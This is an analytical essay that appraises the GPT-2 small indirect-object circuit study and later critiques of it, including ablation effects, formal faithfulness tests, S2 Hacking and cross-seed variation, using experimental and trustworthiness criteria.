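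The last change in the table, which reverses the order of averaging and taking percentages, can make a large difference. Suppose the model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 4.0 / 4.5, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the model scored almost zero on them. The interquartile range, which is less sensitive to such outliers, still reached 50%, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

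Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages from other sentences about people, so the model still had the information that a name should come next. Their 87% therefore measures only how well these heads determine which name the model outputs, once it is going to output one. Replacing activations with zeros would also test the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and a different circuit might be best for that broader task.

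### Formal tests against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the circuit through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each outscore the other about half the time, within ten percentage points.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
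- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. It is possible to pass them, since two circuits that other researchers had deliberately built into small networks passed all three. But we can't infer much about a circuit's quality from its failing the first test, because a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail it completely.

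The minimality result is more useful. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested heads, because a necessary head can have unnecessary connections.

The circuit did much better against random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than those with 90% of the model's connections, so its score is not due to luck. Shi and colleagues also found that ablating the entire model did *less* damage than ablating the circuit alone when they replaced activations with those from similar prompts. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough evidence to judge the circuit.

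### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

Suppose we insert "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the original sentence. Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that discards repeated names has nothing left to output.

Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model. It preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. This is a good test of their account, because the account predicted which extra sentence would cause errors. But the model still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time, and the three steps don't explain how.

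In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both the circuit and the model on such prompts.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

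The test itself supplies the answer, so the circuit does well on sentences that its algorithm can't handle. The circuit includes the connections that carry the signal that "John" is repeated but not those for "Mary", since "Mary" never repeats in the original prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the subject's second occurrence. One S-inhibition head, 8.6, attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model but much more to "John" in the isolated circuit.

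They then searched for circuits for the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. Adding 10 connections for the second "Mary", and 10 more for the third, gave circuits with 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The three-step algorithm doesn't account for word order, but the model also did better when "Mary" came first in the sentence, apparently because head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

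Nainani and colleagues describe this as a circuit that generalises surprisingly well. The heads and most of their roles do generalise, but the circuit as Wang and colleagues specified it does not, because 259% is as much a failure of faithfulness as 40% would be.

### What the heads do outside the task

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that one of them, head 10.7, has a more general function. It lowers a word's score when earlier layers already predict that word and the word appears earlier in the text. "Mary" meets both conditions once the name movers have acted. This also fits the original paper's observation that the negative heads lowered the correct name's score less after the name movers were ablated, since there was then less copying to suppress.

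In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jack Merullo and colleagues reported that the circuit also appears in the larger GPT-2 medium, which uses much of it for a different task, naming the colour of an object in a list. This gives some support for generalising from GPT-2 small, but it also means that "indirect-object circuit" is too narrow a name, because the heads seem to pick one item out of several, and the items need not be names.

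A recent study by He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five networks of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seeds. They looked for the smallest set of heads that, when patched from another prompt, made the network give that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the others needed two. At a required success rate above 95%, some of the five networks needed two heads and others needed three. In one network the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy stayed the same. A head count from one network may therefore be wrong for another that differs only in its seed. These small sets don't refute the claim of 26 heads, because carrying an answer takes fewer heads than working it out.

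Other researchers now use the circuit as a reference point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests a theory of self-repair on it because Wang and colleagues had assigned the heads' roles before the new work began. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why GPT-2 small fails at the task and reports an accuracy of only 79.7%. The original study's figure was 99.3%, and the newer one is probably lower because it uses a stricter definition of success. Ranking "Mary" above every other word is harder than preferring "Mary" to "John", and in the original study the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

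Later research largely supports the broad account, in which the model detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other one. It also found that most of the heads perform the functions that Wang and colleagues assigned to them. However, the score of 87%, the exact list of connections and the rule that discards every repeated name have not held up.

### The appraisal sheets

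Both sheets judge the original paper on what it contained in 2022. The first uses the experimental criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Name movers copy names in over 95% of tests; six heads from three other classes also fit their labels on random text | Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers; the logit difference ignores every word except two names | Good for the main classes, poor for the backup heads |
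| Internal validity | Path patching traces the route from the repeated name to the output; reversing the signals reverses the answer; repeating "Mary" causes the predicted errors | The greedy search finds large gaps; no random sets of heads for comparison; a circuit half the size is more faithful | Strong evidence that these heads produce the answer, weak evidence that the list is complete |
| External validity | Both name orders; a brief look at GPT-2 medium | Fifteen templates and one network; some of the important heads in GPT-2 medium behaved differently | Weak, though the title claims only GPT-2 small |
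| Reliability | Public code and published templates | No error bar or repeat for the 87%; the appendix implies 74% | Not shown |

The second sheet uses the criteria for trustworthiness. Credibility can't include agreement from participants here, so the verdict rests on the other techniques.

| Criterion | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Patching, attention patterns and weights all support the name movers; the researchers looked for failures and published them | No explanation of the groups that the greedy search found; no prompts kept back for a final test | Good |
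| Transferability | Every template, every head and its token position; anyone can download the model | Little about how GPT-2 was trained | Good |
| Dependability | Step-by-step description of path patching; reasons for using averages instead of zeros | No account of how the circuit changes under other reasonable choices | Partial |
| Confirmability | Public code; tables behind the minimality scores; open about an arbitrary cut-off for backup heads | No log of abandoned analyses; the researchers chose the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm" | Partial |

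The last entry has received too little attention. Someone who picks a task because a simple algorithm would solve it is likely to find that algorithm, and may stop looking once the evidence roughly fits. Wang and colleagues openly state their reason for choosing the task, as confirmability requires, but a reader should still expect their account to be tidier than the network, and the importance of word order suggests that it is.

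### What each sheet would have caught

| Known weakness | Experimental sheet | Trustworthiness sheet |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the type of ablation | Yes, under reliability | Yes, under dependability |
| The circuit matches the model poorly on many single prompts | Yes, by asking for the spread behind the average | Partly, through negative cases |
| The circuit has surplus connections | Yes, by asking for a random comparison | No |
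| Other seeds may need different numbers of heads | Yes, under external validity | No |
| Negative and backup heads have other jobs in ordinary text | Partly, under construct validity | Yes, through long work on varied text |
| The choice of task favoured a tidy answer | No | Yes, under confirmability |
| The ablation hides the second "Mary" from the circuit | No | No |

The experimental sheet catches more errors than Guba's criteria do, and most of the errors it catches affect the numerical results. It catches more because it requires comparisons, such as random circuits, other ablations and other seeds. A study of one network could satisfy Guba's criteria without any of these.

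The sheets differ most clearly on how well the findings apply to other networks. External validity is weak because Wang and colleagues studied only one network in depth, but transferability is good because they described it so well. Both verdicts are fair. The description helped Merullo and colleagues and He and colleagues know what to look for in other models, but nobody could have predicted what those two teams found from it alone.

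Two problems appear on both sheets under different names. The unexplained groups from the greedy search count as evidence of missing components under internal validity and as an unresolved negative case under credibility. The effect of the choice of ablation falls under reliability on one sheet and dependability on the other. Dependability is more useful here, because Miller and colleagues' explanation that each ablation defines a slightly different task is more informative than a wide error bar.

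Neither sheet would have exposed S2 Hacking. To catch it, an appraiser would have needed to notice that the circuit's missing connections were exactly the ones a repeated "Mary" would use. Both sheets rest on the assumption that the ablation is a neutral way of isolating the circuit, and neither includes a check for whether the test itself could supply the answer.

### Where another appraiser could differ

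The verdict on S2 Hacking is open to challenge. Wang and colleagues had already written sentences with both names repeated and run the model on them, so they only needed to run the circuit on them too. An appraiser who takes negative case analysis seriously might have asked for that test, in which case the trustworthiness sheet deserves the credit.

Internal validity is the hardest criterion to score, because the mark depends on how one reads the paper's claim. If the claim is that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism, the mark should be much lower, because a gap of 3.09 is almost as large as the behaviour itself. The mark can be higher if the paper claims only to have found one route from the repeated name to the output. The abstract's statement that the tests "point to remaining gaps" slightly favours this second reading.

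Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the site's 27 criteria to the paper and judges it "causally suggestive", approaching "mechanistically supported", with weak external validity. The overall verdict is close to the one here, but one of the reasons given for it is wrong. The case study treats the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads as inferred from the order of the layers, but Wang and colleagues tested that link by path patching.

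Lin and Liu are harsher. In their audit, they find that the paper only partially discusses its assumptions, includes no test that could refute them, and uses validation scores to support causal claims. The criticism about scores is reasonable for the 87% figure. The criticism about refutation is less clear-cut, because the paper's account would have been seriously undermined if the model had handled the sentences that repeat "Mary" as easily as the originals. Lin and Liu could answer that those sentences test the account but not the assumptions behind the patching. Nainani and colleagues' results support that answer, since the assumption that failed was about what the ablation removes.
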